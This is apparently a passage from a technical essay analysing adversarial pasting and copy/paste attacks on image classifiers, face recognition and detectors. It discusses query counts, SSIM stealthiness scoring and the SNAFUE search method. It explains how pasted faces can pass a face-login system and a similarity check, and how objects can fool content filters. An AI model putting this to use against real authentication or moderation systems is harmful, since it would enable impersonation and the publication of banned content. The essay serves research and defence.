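In a June 2023 workshop paper, Bunzel and Graner extended the attack to two other models. According to the abstract, a successful attack took an average of 4.6 queries on a FaceNet model and 1.8 on an ImageNet classifier, compared with 7.7 on the competition's model.

An average of 1.8 queries is close to the minimum of 1. At least a fifth of the attacks must have succeeded with the first image, because otherwise the average would be higher.

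A rough calculation turns the three averages into shares of placements that work. If every trial were a random placement with the same chance $p$ of success, the average number of queries up to and including the first success would be

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{1}{p}$$

An average of 7.7 queries then corresponds to about 13% of placements succeeding, 4.6 to about 22% and 1.8 to about 56%. Real pairs differ in difficulty, so these shares are only a guide.

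It is tempting to conclude that the ImageNet classifier was four times as easy to fool as the competition's model. However, the abstract gives the averages without the experimental design behind them, so the figures of 4.6 and 1.8 can't be checked or compared on equal terms. Several choices could account for the gap:

- The ImageNet attack may have aimed at a particular label or merely at any wrong one, which is much easier.
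- The FaceNet figure depends on the distance threshold for a match. A more generous threshold means fewer queries.
- The competition required a stealthiness of at least 0.5. Without a similar condition for the other two models, the attacker could simply have pasted a larger picture.
- The organisers had hardened the competition's model, while a standard research model may have had no protection at all.

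All three averages come from the same two researchers, and there is little sign of later work on the method. Bunzel's own publication list runs to 2026 and contains no further title about pasting attacks. Both researchers took part in a newer contest on defending face recognition, described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev et al., 2025). The organisers supplied images from ten kinds of attack for training and used four kinds for the final test. None of these attacks involved pasting in another person's face.

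### What an average leaves out

A low average query count can hide failed attacks. Suppose that half of 100 attacks succeed on the second query and the rest fail within a budget of 200. The average is 2 queries over the successful attacks, but 101 over all attacks if each failure counts as 200. Researchers therefore usually report the success rate as well, and Zheng and colleagues measure progress in black-box attacks by the two numbers together. The confidence totals from the competition rule out many hidden failures there, but the abstract gives no success rate for the 2023 figures.

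Even without failures, a few hard cases can greatly raise the average. If 80 of the 90 pairs had needed three queries each and the other ten about 45 each, the average would still have been 7.7, but the median would have been three. *ADBA* (2024) reports a median as well as a success rate and an average. Its label-only attack, which makes small pixel changes, succeeded on more than 99.3% of images across six models, with an average of under 800 queries and a median of under 400. An average so far above the median is typical when a minority of images need far more queries than the rest.

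The size of the pasted picture affects the number of queries even more. If the attacker may cover the whole source image with a photograph of the target that the model recognises, the first query succeeds. But the result is then just a picture of the target, which would not count as an attack.

Chen and colleagues deal with this by making the size the thing to minimise. Their attack, DevoPatch, cuts a rectangle out of an image of the target class and puts it at the same place in the source image. It needs only the label that the model returns. Four whole numbers, the coordinates of two opposite corners, describe the rectangle completely. If $M$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside, and $x_t$ is the target picture, the problem is

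$$\min_{M} \; \|x - x^*\|_0 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x^*) = t, \qquad x^* = (1-M)\odot x + M\odot x_t$$

where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the pixels that changed. Chen and colleagues then judge an attack by the area of the patch and by how often it succeeds within a fixed number of queries. In these terms, a result like "1.8 queries" is incomplete until one knows how much of the image the pasted object covered.

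A limit on the overall change can raise the number of queries a hundredfold. Diehl and colleagues, whose pasted cut-outs typically changed the label within ten tries, did not count that as success. They also required the altered image to lie within a distance of 25.89 of the original, where distance means the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. For their images of 299 by 299 pixels, this is the distance that results from changing every number by 5% of its range. Few cut-outs met the limit straight away, although a picture of a snake did so on the first query. In the other cases the attack had to shrink the change step by step:

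| Starting point | Success within 500 queries | Within 1,000 | Within 5,000 | Within 15,000 | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest whole image of the target class | 4% | 9% | 46% | 80% | 5,485 |
| Pasted cut-out | 29% | 38% | 75% | 90% | 1,541 |
| Pasted cut-out, with a better-tuned attack | 32% | 49% | 86% | 96% | 1,028 |

An attack using the same pasted cut-outs therefore takes ten queries or a thousand, depending on whether the change has to be small. The competition's threshold of 0.5 was much looser in practice, since an image with a complete second face pasted in could meet it. For this reason, surveys usually report the distance next to the query count. The comparison tables in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019), for example, list the model, average number of queries, average distance and success rate.

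The choice of target can also distort the average query count. An attacker who just wants to get into a building can impersonate whichever authorized person is easiest, while one who wants a particular person's account can't choose. The competition required contestants to attack all 90 pairs, so they could not drop the hard ones. But it used only ten people and one official photograph of each, a small sample of the faces a real system might recognize.

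Success in the competition only required the target class to come first. In the face login story, the company lets a user in if the confidence is "high enough", but the announcement gives no threshold. An image that barely comes first among ten classes might not pass this check. The average number of queries needed to reach a confidence of, for example, 0.99 would be more informative for that case, and is presumably between 8 and 200.

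### Face swapping as an alternative

Another contestant, Ryan Reeves, also started from real photographs of the targets but swapped faces instead of pasting one next to the other. A face-swapping program redraws the face in a picture with another person's features and is designed to keep the original pose and expression. The result contains one face, while a pasted image often contains two.

Reeves had written such a program before the contest, but it had little success, which Adversa AI attributes to the model's hardening. An existing algorithm called SimSwap worked better. Reeves collected hundreds of celebrity headshots from Google image search, tried them and kept the ones that gave the highest confidence. He then blended the swapped image with the original to raise the confidence further.

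He also tried many image dimensions and found that resizing alone could move the confidence from about 0.50 to 0.99 or more. Resizing a photograph doesn't change who is in it, so this sensitivity probably comes from the steps before recognition, where the system finds, crops and rescales the face.

Reeves finished sixth, with a total confidence of 89.03 and a stealthiness of 52.79. His confidence was 0.97 short of 90, a gap several hundred times as large as the pasting attack's. The total doesn't show whether one image failed almost completely while the rest were nearly perfect, or whether none failed and the 90 averaged about 0.989.

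Adversa AI gives no query count for Reeves, so the two methods can't be compared by number of queries. If he tested each of his hundreds of headshots on the competition's model, he must have made hundreds of queries before he began blending. Bunzel and Graner used the ten official photographs and made their queries to decide how to place them.

They had also tried to combine two people's faces more smoothly with StyleGAN, a neural network that generates realistic faces. StyleGAN represents each face as a list of numbers, and averaging two lists produces a face between the two. In initial tests, these morphed images never exceeded a stealthiness of 0.5. The network blended the backgrounds as well as the faces, which changed pixels all over the picture.

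## Is the altered image a deception or a correct answer?

A photograph of A with B's face pasted into it does contain B's face, so a classifier that answers "B" may not be making a mistake. The same is true when a classifier answers "toaster" for a kitchen scene with a toaster pasted into it. Bunzel and Graner partly concede this, since they expected the confidence to rise because the altered image includes another person's face.

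The objection matters because the usual definition of an adversarial example requires an error. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for inputs that an attacker designed to make a model make a mistake. If "B" is a correct answer, the pasting attack doesn't meet this definition.

### Which face reached the network?

Because the competition's system cropped a detected face before recognition, whether "B" was a mistake depends on what the crop contained. It can hardly have been A's face alone, because the paste would have left those pixels unchanged and the network would have answered "A" as before. Two possibilities remain:

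- The crop contained B's face and little else. The network then received an ordinary picture of B and named it correctly. If anything went wrong, it was the step that picked B's face over A's.
- The crop contained parts of both faces, for instance because B's face overlapped A's cheek. The network then had to name a mixture, and neither name is clearly right.

When B's face was at the border of the photograph, well away from A's, the detector most likely passed B's face to the classifier. It is harder to guess why. If the system always took the largest face, enlarging B's face should have raised the confidence once it became larger than A's. Bunzel and Graner found no correlation between size and confidence, which is weak evidence against that rule. The system may have taken the face with the highest detection score, or it may have checked every face and returned the best match for the target.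 In that last case, the answer "B" would mean only that B is somewhere in the picture, which is true.

Other contestants' experiences suggest that the crop mattered, and that pasting in part of B's photograph was not always enough. According to Adversa AI, Jérôme Rony designed his pixel changes to work on whichever patch of the image the detector extracted. Alexander Meinke, the winner, started by pasting part of the target's photograph into the source image, much as Bunzel and Graner did, but the system did not accept the result until he had optimised it further. That extra step would have been unnecessary if the system simply identified whoever was in the picture.

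### One label for many objects

An ImageNet classifier normally has no separate step that picks out one object, so the ambiguity comes from the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) describes how the dataset's makers searched the internet for pictures of a class and asked people whether that class was present in each one. Nobody had to decide which object was the main one. By that procedure, a kitchen scene with a toaster pasted into it is a valid picture of a toaster and of anything else in the scene that has its own class.

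Beyer and colleagues collected new labels for ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which researchers use for testing. They kept the old label wherever a set of models all agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five people judged each image against up to eight candidate labels at a time. About 29% of the relabelled images contained several objects, or an object for which ImageNet has more than one name.

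The new labels led to a new measure, ReaL accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it is in the set $L(x)$ of all valid labels for image $x$. This way of grading settles the toaster case in the model's favour. If people recognise the pasted object as belonging to class $t$, then $t$ is in $L(x^*)$, and so

$$f(x^*) = t \quad\Rightarrow\quad f(x^*) \in L(x^*)$$

Under ReaL accuracy, every successful targeted attack with a recognisable object is a correct answer. Beyer and colleagues told their raters to answer "yes" only if they were 95% sure that the object was there. If the pasted picture were too faint, or too far outside the frame, for people to recognise, naming the target would be an error even by this more generous standard.

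Estimates of how many ImageNet pictures have several valid labels vary widely. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole validation set and found 33.3%, while four earlier efforts found between 11% and 22%. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) mentions a study of a smaller sample in which 40–60% of the images had multiple labels. The share also depends on which pictures are chosen. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) reports about 16% for the original validation set and about 48% for ImageNetV2, a later collection meant to replicate it.

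Labels vary partly with how closely people look at an image. Volkov and colleagues first asked their annotators to label every visible object. They dropped this rule because some objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the context. In the end, they asked annotators to label what stands out on first viewing. Under that rule, one annotator might label a half-transparent toaster in a corner and another might not.

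Volkov and colleagues argue that a single label can't be justified as the name of the dominant object, because people disagree about which object is dominant and many pictures contain several equally prominent ones. They add that the original label usually reflects the search query that found the picture, and often doesn't name the most prominent object.

Networks nevertheless learn to guess which of several true labels ImageNet has recorded. More than 75% of the pictures that show a desktop computer also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model picking a valid label at random would match the recorded label "desktop computer" only about 30% of the time. Two of the best networks then available matched it 71% of the time. They had learned the labeling habits of the people who built the dataset, as well as what the objects look like. When a pasted object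 changes such a network's answer, the new answer may depart from these habits and still be correct.

Untargeted attacks have a related problem, because any answer that differs from the recorded label counts as a success. Volkov and colleagues show a picture labelled "computer mouse" that also contains a keyboard, a desk and a mobile phone. A paste that hid the mouse could change the answer to "computer keyboard", which would count as a success although the picture does contain a keyboard. Correct answers are often counted as errors even without an attacker. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a review of models' remaining errors on ImageNet pictures with several labels, in which nearly half of the errors turned out to be valid alternatives.

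The average of 1.8 queries that Bunzel and Graner report for an ImageNet classifier would therefore be more informative if we knew how many of the answers were wrong under multi-label grading. Very few could have been wrong. But the objection doesn't apply when the model's answer is neither the original object nor the pasted one.

### What the system does with the answer

A correct label can still lead to a wrong decision. Suppose a social media service uses a classifier to block banned pictures, and someone pastes a dog into one of them. If the classifier answers "dog", the label is true, but the banned content is still there, and the service publishes a picture it should have blocked.

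The same reasoning applies to the face login in the competition's story. The system should refuse the login because B is not the one logging in, whether or not the photograph "shows B". Tremoço and colleagues similarly describe the danger of impersonation as unauthorised users gaining access.

Gilmer and colleagues supply a more general version of this reply. They reviewed research on defences against small pixel changes and concluded that most of it did not correspond to any real security problem. Attackers differ in how free they are to change the input, and the paper distinguishes five cases:

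- **Indistinguishable perturbation:** the attacker starts from a given image, and nobody may be able to tell that it has changed.
- **Content-preserving perturbation:** the attacker starts from a given image and may change it visibly, as long as it still shows the same thing.
- **Non-suspicious input:** the attacker may submit any image that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input:** the attacker may submit any image that contains a certain kind of content, such as an advertisement in a spam email.
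- **Unconstrained input:** the attacker may submit anything.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) reports looking for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that people can't see, and finding no compelling example. People who illegally stream a boxing match, for instance, crop the video or add a border to get past copyright filters, and their viewers see the changes and don't mind. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can show the camera anything.

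Pasting another face at the edge of A's photograph preserves the content, since A is still fully visible, but the result would look suspicious to anyone who saw it. Pasting the face over A's hides A's face and usually makes the photograph look fake. So pasting can be a realistic attack where no person looks at the image, or where the people who do look don't object.

Visible changes can also produce answers that are clearly wrong. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across pictures of handwritten digits and gave them to a network trained to resist small pixel changes. The median attack needed six queries to produce a wrong answer. Unlike a photograph with two faces in it, which does show two people, a "3" with a line through it still has only one correct label.

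The demand for realism is also an argument against pasting. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether an attacker would have an easier way to reach the same goal. In their best-known example, researchers had computed stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign, but a vandal can knock the sign over. Similarly, an attacker who wants to log in as B and has a photograph of B to paste could upload the photograph unaltered. That would presumably work at least as well, unless the system can recognise a copied photograph, in which case the pasted copy might fail too.

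Pasting is useful only if the attacker needs to keep the rest of the picture. An attacker trying to get past the filter does, because the goal is to publish the banned picture. Attackers in the competition also did, because of the stealthiness threshold. In an actual login by uploaded photograph, it is hard to see why the attacker would want A in the picture.

Sharif and colleagues had proposed printed glasses that make a recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera. The guard may also compare the person with the picture of the system's match, and a pasted face would immediately fail that comparison.

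### How a visible face can count as stealthy

The competition required the altered image to resemble the source image, but it measured the resemblance with a formula. Adversa AI described the stealthiness score as structural similarity, and Bunzel and Graner presumed it came from the structural similarity index (SSIM). Wang, Bovik and colleagues introduced this index in *Image Quality Assessment* (2004) to estimate how good a compressed or otherwise distorted picture looks next to the original.

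SSIM compares two images through a small window, 11 by 11 pixels in the original version, which moves across both of them pixel by pixel. If $x$ and $y$ are now the contents of the window in the two images, the similarity is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness and $\sigma^2$ the variance, which measures contrast. The covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ measures whether the light and dark parts of the two windows line up. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero. For brightness values from 0 to 255, they are about 6.5 and 58.5. Identical windows score 1.

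For example, a window of pixels might show a pale wall with an average brightness of 200 and a variance of 100. A pasted face then covers the wall with dark hair that has an average brightness of 100 and a variance of 900, in a pattern unrelated to the wall's. The brightness part of the formula gives 0.80, and the rest of the formula gives 58.5 / 1,058.5, or 0.055. The window's similarity is the product of the two, about 0.04.

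So the formula does register the paste where it happens. The information gets lost in the next step, which averages over all the windows. If a share $a$ of the windows changes and their average similarity drops to $s$, while the others stay at 1, the score for the whole image is

$$1 - a(1-s)$$

If 10% of the windows fall to 0.1, the mean is still 0.91. With $s = 0.1$, the score drops below the competition's threshold of 0.5 only when the paste covers more than 56% of the image.

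Mild changes to the whole picture can lower the similarity score much more. *Structural Similarity Based Image Quality Assessment* (Wang, Bovik and Sheikh, 2005) shows several distorted versions of a portrait of Einstein. A blurred copy scores 0.69 and a heavily compressed one 0.66. Both still show only Einstein, yet they score far below a picture in which a stranger's face covers a tenth of the area.

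The StyleGAN morph failed because of the same arithmetic. Its blended background left hardly any window with a score of 1, and if every window falls to 0.45, the mean is 0.45 and the image misses the threshold. Pictures with half an extra head at the border passed the stealth test, but the morph failed it, even though a viewer might take a good morph for an ordinary portrait of one person.

Bunzel and Graner suspected that pastes at the border scored near 1.0 because the formula considered only the area near the source face. A plain average over the whole picture could also explain much of the result, because the competition's photographs tended to contain a lot of background. Suppose a face fills 15% of the picture. If half of it lies outside the frame, it covers 7.5% and the score is about 0.93. If it is also shrunk to 60% of its original width and height, it covers 2.7% and the score is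 about 0.98.

The plain average explains the effect of position less well. It depends on how many windows change and by how much, but not on where they are, yet position was the setting that mattered most for stealthiness. Part of the effect must come from the border, which cuts off some of the pasted face. Another part could come from weights. The 2005 chapter by Wang, Bovik and Sheikh allows for a weighted average,

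$$\sum_j W_j \cdot \text{SSIM}_j, \qquad \sum_j W_j = 1$$

so that some regions count for more than others. If the organisers gave all the weight to the area around A's face, a paste anywhere else would score exactly 1. Bunzel and Graner's suspicion is therefore plausible, though the published description of the score is too short to confirm it.

SSIM has other weaknesses. *Understanding SSIM* (2020) points out that the original definition didn't specify a colour space, and that SSIM can give unexpected results even for simple pairs of images. Wang and colleagues used only the brightness of each pixel in their 2004 tests. A program that does the same will miss any colour change that leaves brightness unchanged.

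Similarity scores also match human perception poorly when the changes are small. In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) altered photographs of faces with four perturbation attacks and asked online workers whether each picture had been digitally altered. Each picture was decided by a majority vote of 11 people, and random guessing would have been right half the time. Two of the attacks, each at one strength setting, had the same average structural dissimilarity (0.033), but the majority judged 54% of the pictures correctly for one and 71% for the other. The survey did not include pasted faces, but a second face in the corner is presumably easier to spot than faint noise.

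CUJO AI reports that Meinke suggested making more use of the stealthiness score in the next competition. Doing so with the same formula would have favoured pasting at the border even more. If a contest's images are meant to fool people, then people need to look at them, or at least at the leading entries.

### Who checks the image, and for what?

Whether a pasted image deceives anyone depends on who or what checks it, and on what the right outcome would have been. The same kind of image can be a correct answer in one setting and a successful attack in another:

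| Setting | Who or what checks the image | Right outcome | Result if the model names the pasted face or object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching a photo album for B | The owner, who sees the results | Include the photo | Correct answer |
| Face login with an uploaded photo | Only the model | Refuse access | Deception, but an unaltered photo of B might work as well |
| Photo check by a clerk who uses face recognition | The model and the clerk | Reject the photo | The model errs, but the clerk would probably notice |
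| Filter for banned pictures | Only the model, before publication | Block the picture | Deception, even though the label is true |
| ImageNet test with one label per picture | The recorded label | Name the recorded object | Counts as an error |
| ImageNet test with all valid labels | The set of labels | Name any object that is there | Correct answer |

The 2022 competition matches the login most closely, with a similarity formula as a second check. In its scenario, the 90 successful images were deceptions because the system would have let the wrong person in. The ImageNet classifier has no such scenario. Nobody gains access when the network answers "toaster", so the answer is a mistake only if the network's task was to name what was in the picture before it was altered.

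## When does an ordinary object change the answer, and when does it fail?

An inserted object can change a classifier's answer for two reasons. It may belong to the target class, as when an attacker pastes in a toaster to get the answer "toaster". Or it may be something else that the model associates with the target class. For example, one ImageNet classifier tends to label a photograph of an envelope "carton" when someone pastes a cat into it.

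The answer "carton" is clearly a mistake, whereas "toaster" is arguably correct for a picture that contains a toaster. But to exploit a mistake like "carton", the attacker has to find out which objects the model confuses with the target, which is much harder than finding a picture of a toaster.

### Finding objects that a model confuses with the target

Most research on such confusions comes from people looking for flaws in models, who call the method a copy/paste attack. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, found several examples partly by hand. They first used a ResNet50 network's gradients to optimise patches against it. They adjusted the internal values of BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic pictures, rather than the pixels directly, so the patches contained recognisable shapes instead of noise.

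The patches that made the network mistake bees for flies showed coloured circles. These suggested a traffic light, so the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of one into a picture of a bee. The network had classified the original picture as a bee with 55% confidence, but it classified the altered picture as a fly with 97% confidence. Using the same method, the researchers found that a blue object could make the network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one.

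For most pairs of classes, no more than ten photographs were tried. However, the examples in the paper are the six source images, out of 50, in which the paste most raised the model's confidence in the target class. The experiment shows that such combinations exist, but not how common they are.

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automated the search. Their method, SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings), looks for natural patches that affect the network in a similar way to synthetic ones. For one source class and one target class, it works like this:

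1. Use the image generator to train 30 synthetic patches that push any picture of the source class towards the target class, wherever the patch goes. Keep the best ten.
2. Run these ten patches and 265,457 natural patches through the network. Record each patch's embedding, which here means the activations in the layer before the last.
3. Discard every natural patch for which the target class is among the network's top ten answers. Of the rest, keep the 300 whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch.
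4. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that raise the target's confidence the most.

The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Before comparing them, SNAFUE multiplies the $j$-th number in each synthetic embedding by a weight

$$w_j = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\sigma_j}{\mu_j}\right)$$

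where $\mu_j$ is the average of that number over the ten synthetic patches and $\sigma_j$ its standard deviation. If a number averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its weight is 0.75. If it varies by more than its own average, it drops out, because the synthetic patches evidently don't need it.

SNAFUE's patches are unaltered pieces of photographs, but finding them requires the model's gradients in step 1 and its internal activations in step 2. An attacker without that access could run SNAFUE on a surrogate and hope that both models confuse the same objects. Trying every natural patch on the target model instead would take more than 13 million queries for one pair of classes, with one query for each combination of patch and source photograph.

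Casper and colleagues knew from earlier work of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet models. SNAFUE found working patches for all nine, usually with objects similar to the ones people had found.

They suggest two causes for the confusions. One is bias in the training data. Cats like to sit in cardboard boxes, so the training photographs of cartons presumably include a lot of cats. Similarly, adding a young child to a picture of a bicycle built for two can change the network's answer to "tricycle". The other cause is that the network represents different things in similar ways, such as black and white birds and killer whales, or red cars and fiddler crabs.

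The filter in step 3 is supposed to remove the target object itself, but it doesn't always work. For example, one of SNAFUE's attacks pastes an African elephant into a picture of a hippopotamus and gets the answer "Indian elephant", which is hardly different from pasting in the target.

People can also find it hard to tell which feature of a patch matters. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, trained a network to give a wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain trigger, such as a fork or a smiley. They then showed people the pictures produced by nine search tools and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options. SNAFUE was among the best tools, but people chose correctly no more than half of the time on average with any of the nine.

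In the same study, ordinary objects were unreliable triggers even when the researchers had planted the association. Forks, apples, sandwiches and donuts that were already part of the photograph changed the answer in only 31–43% of test images, compared with 92–98% for patches such as the smiley, which the researchers had pasted into training images.

### Related and unrelated classes

To measure how often copy/paste attacks work, Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet18 network. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they targeted the five classes that the network most easily confused with it. This gave 5,000 pairs of related classes, with ten natural patches for each pair. They enlarged every patch to 100 by 100 pixels and pasted it at random positions into 256 by 256 images, so it covered about 15% of each image.

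As a control, they cut patches from the centre of target-class photographs and selected the best ones just as strictly. They also tested 100 pairs of unrelated classes, using ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten things seen in traffic as targets. They chose these classes because a car that fails to recognise a pedestrian is a realistic danger.

| Source and target | Patches | Worked on at least half of the source images |
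|---|---|---|
| Related classes | Chosen by SNAFUE | 6.9% (3,451 of 50,000) |
| Related classes | Cut from target-class photographs | 10.4% |
| Unrelated classes | Chosen by SNAFUE | 0.1% (1 of 1,000) |

The success rate is the share of images that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the share it assigns to that class without the patch. The subtraction matters for related classes, which the network sometimes confuses even without a patch. The paper appears to use the same 50 photographs to choose the patches and to measure their success. If so, all the rates are probably a little too high, though the comparison with the control should still be fair.

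The most surprising result came from the control, where nine out of ten pieces of target-class photographs failed to change the answer on half of the source images, even after careful selection. One possible reason is that a piece from the centre of a photograph may show only fur or metal instead of a complete object. Another is that a patch covering 15% of the image usually leaves the original object visible, and that object may still be more salient to the network.

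For related classes, SNAFUE's patches were about two-thirds as effective as pieces of the target itself. In about 19% of the pairs of source and target classes, the best natural patch fooled the network on at least half of the source images. In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one natural patch fooled it on at least one image.

For unrelated classes, the synthetic patches usually still worked on more than half of the source images, so the network could be fooled at these sizes and positions. The natural patches did not fool it reliably. Perhaps no ordinary object has the same effect as the synthetic pattern, or perhaps the right object was missing from the collection or the search failed to find it. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the limitation is in SNAFUE or in copy/paste attacks generally.

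Yet 54% of the natural patches for unrelated classes worked on at least one source image. This sounds like a lot, but a patch had 50 chances to succeed. If every image had the same chance of being misclassified, 1.5% per image would be enough:

$$1-(1-0.0154)^{50} \approx 0.54$$

Some pairs must have been much harder than others. Only 87 of the 100 pairs had a patch among their ten that worked at least once. If each patch had independently had a 54% chance of working at least once, nearly all the pairs would have had one.

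### Why one image can need so few queries

These low success rates seem to conflict with the average of 1.8 queries that Bunzel and Graner report for an ImageNet classifier, partly because the two studies count success differently. SNAFUE's patches had to work on at least half of the images in a class, at random positions. An attacker with a single image needs only one success and can keep trying other positions. A patch that works in one out of ten attempts fails SNAFUE's test, but such an attacker would need only about ten queries with it on a typical image.

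The one-in-1,000 figure is also for objects outside the target class. An attacker who pastes in the target itself should do better. Diehl and colleagues picked the target class at random for each image, so it was mostly unrelated to the source, yet their cut-outs usually worked within ten tries. Unlike SNAFUE's control patches, these cut-outs were not simply taken from the centre of the photograph.

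But neither difference is enough to explain an average as low as 1.8. In 2021, Casper and colleagues also tried using photographs of the target class as patches, shrunk to a sixteenth of the image. The classifier's average confidence in the target class was 0.0024, or 0.0018 when the patches were pieces cut from the middle of the photographs. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.001. Brown and colleagues had used a picture of a real toaster as a similar control for their optimised patch.

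An average of 0.0024 limits how often the target can have won. Even if its confidence was zero in all the other images, the share of pastes that gave it a confidence of 0.5 or more can't have been higher than

$$\frac{0.0024}{0.5} = 0.0048$$

or about one in 200. At that rate, an attacker trying random placements would need more than 200 queries on average. A class can come first with a confidence below 0.5, so the true number may be smaller, but it is very unlikely to be anywhere near two.

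Better placement probably helps. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), the most thorough test of where a patch works best, moved ten optimised patches across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in steps of two pixels, at three sizes, and found stable hot spots where the network was especially vulnerable. Natural objects may have similar hot spots, though the experiment didn't include any. But an attack that succeeds after two queries has barely searched for a good position.

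A larger paste is therefore the most likely explanation, unless any wrong answer counted as a success in the 2023 attack. Pasting the same objects at several sizes, with a fixed target label, would show how much size contributes.

### Inserted objects and detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and labels each box separately, rather than giving the whole image one label. We might therefore expect a pasted object only to add another box.

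Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, showed that pasting an object into a scene could cause errors in the object detectors of the time. They used photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 labelled categories of objects. They cut an elephant out of one photograph along its outline and moved it across a picture of a living room. In many positions the detector missed the elephant completely, and in one it labelled the elephant "chair". The results for other objects in the room also changed. The detector no longer found a cup and a book, and it labelled a chair "couch".

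To measure the effect, they moved inserted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. Let $D$ be the set of boxes in the original image and $D'$ the set after the insertion. They paired up boxes with the same label so that the total overlap was as large as possible, and then computed

$$S = \frac{\sum w}{\max(|D'|-1,\ |D|)}$$

where $w$ is the overlap of each pair, from 0 to 1. Subtracting 1 keeps the new object's own box from lowering the score. If nothing else in the image changes, $S$ is 1.

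With a threshold of 0.5, the original detections changed substantially in 20.6% of positions. This fell to 6.7% when Rosenfeld and colleagues left out positions where the new object covered more than a fifth of any other object, and to 4.5% when they kept only positions where it covered nothing. So most of the effect came from covering other objects, but the insertion sometimes changed detections of objects it didn't cover.

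"The Elephant in the Room" suggests that these errors occur mainly because detectors mix an object's features with those of its surroundings. In one image, a partly hidden cat was labeled "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box didn't help, but also blacking out the non-cat pixels inside it changed the label to "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed the label to "dog".

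Another possible cause is the sharp edge around a cut-out object, which rarely occurs in natural photographs. Bunzel and Graner's soft masks should reduce this problem. Sharp edges can't be the whole explanation, though, because edges around the elephant don't easily explain why the model stops detecting a cup elsewhere in the room.

These results show that a small shift in the pasted object's position can change the answer, so it is worth trying several positions, but the attacker has little control over the result. If the model doesn't detect a pasted elephant, the attack fails for someone who wants the answer "elephant", but it may satisfy someone who only wants the model to miss the cup. Missing the cup is clearly an error as long as the cup is still visible.

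### Vision transformers, CLIP and multimodal models

The classifiers and detectors described so far are mostly older convolutional networks. There seems to be no published test of Bunzel and Graner's attack on newer types of model, but experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of what to expect. They cover three overlapping groups:

- Vision transformers cut an image into small squares and let the squares exchange information.
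- CLIP and its relatives learn from captioned images to place pictures and texts in a common embedding space. They classify an image by finding the label text closest to it.
- Multimodal language models answer questions about images in words.

All three kinds of model still rely on which objects usually appear together. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, measured this with a score based on the share $p$ of COCO images in which each category appears:

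$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}}{-\log p(i,j)}$$

The score is positive if two categories appear together more often than chance would predict, and negative if less often. Toasters and microwaves score high, toasters and cars score low, and toasters never appear with giraffes.

On real photographs, the models recognised objects less well when they appeared alongside objects they aren't usually seen with. The gap ranged from 5.4 percentage points for a transformer-based detector to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. More training data didn't solve the problem. OpenCLIP learned from five times as many images as the original CLIP, which had a slightly smaller gap of 9.5 points.

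The researchers also generated scenes that combined objects never found together in COCO. People named the main object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone and in 97.3% of scenes with these combinations. The accuracy of a fine-tuned DINOv3, a vision transformer, fell from 98% to 67%.

This effect should matter for pasting, although nobody pasted anything into these scenes. A toaster is harder for the model to recognise in a meadow than in a kitchen, which makes a targeted attack harder. But the toaster may also make the cow that was already there harder to recognise, which helps an attacker who only wants a wrong answer. This may partly explain why SNAFUE did so much better with related classes.

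CLIP models also care a great deal about where an object is. Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, used photographs of an object placed on, under or beside a chair or table. The model had to choose between four descriptions: the object alone, the furniture alone, both, or something wrong. The correct answer was always "both":

| Model | Correct with the object on the furniture | Correct with the object under or beside it |
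|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 62.9% | 31.9% |
| OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 94.2% | 76.7% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-B/32 | 65.7% | 10.5% |
| OpenCLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| SigLIP (512) | 97.1% | 69.6% |

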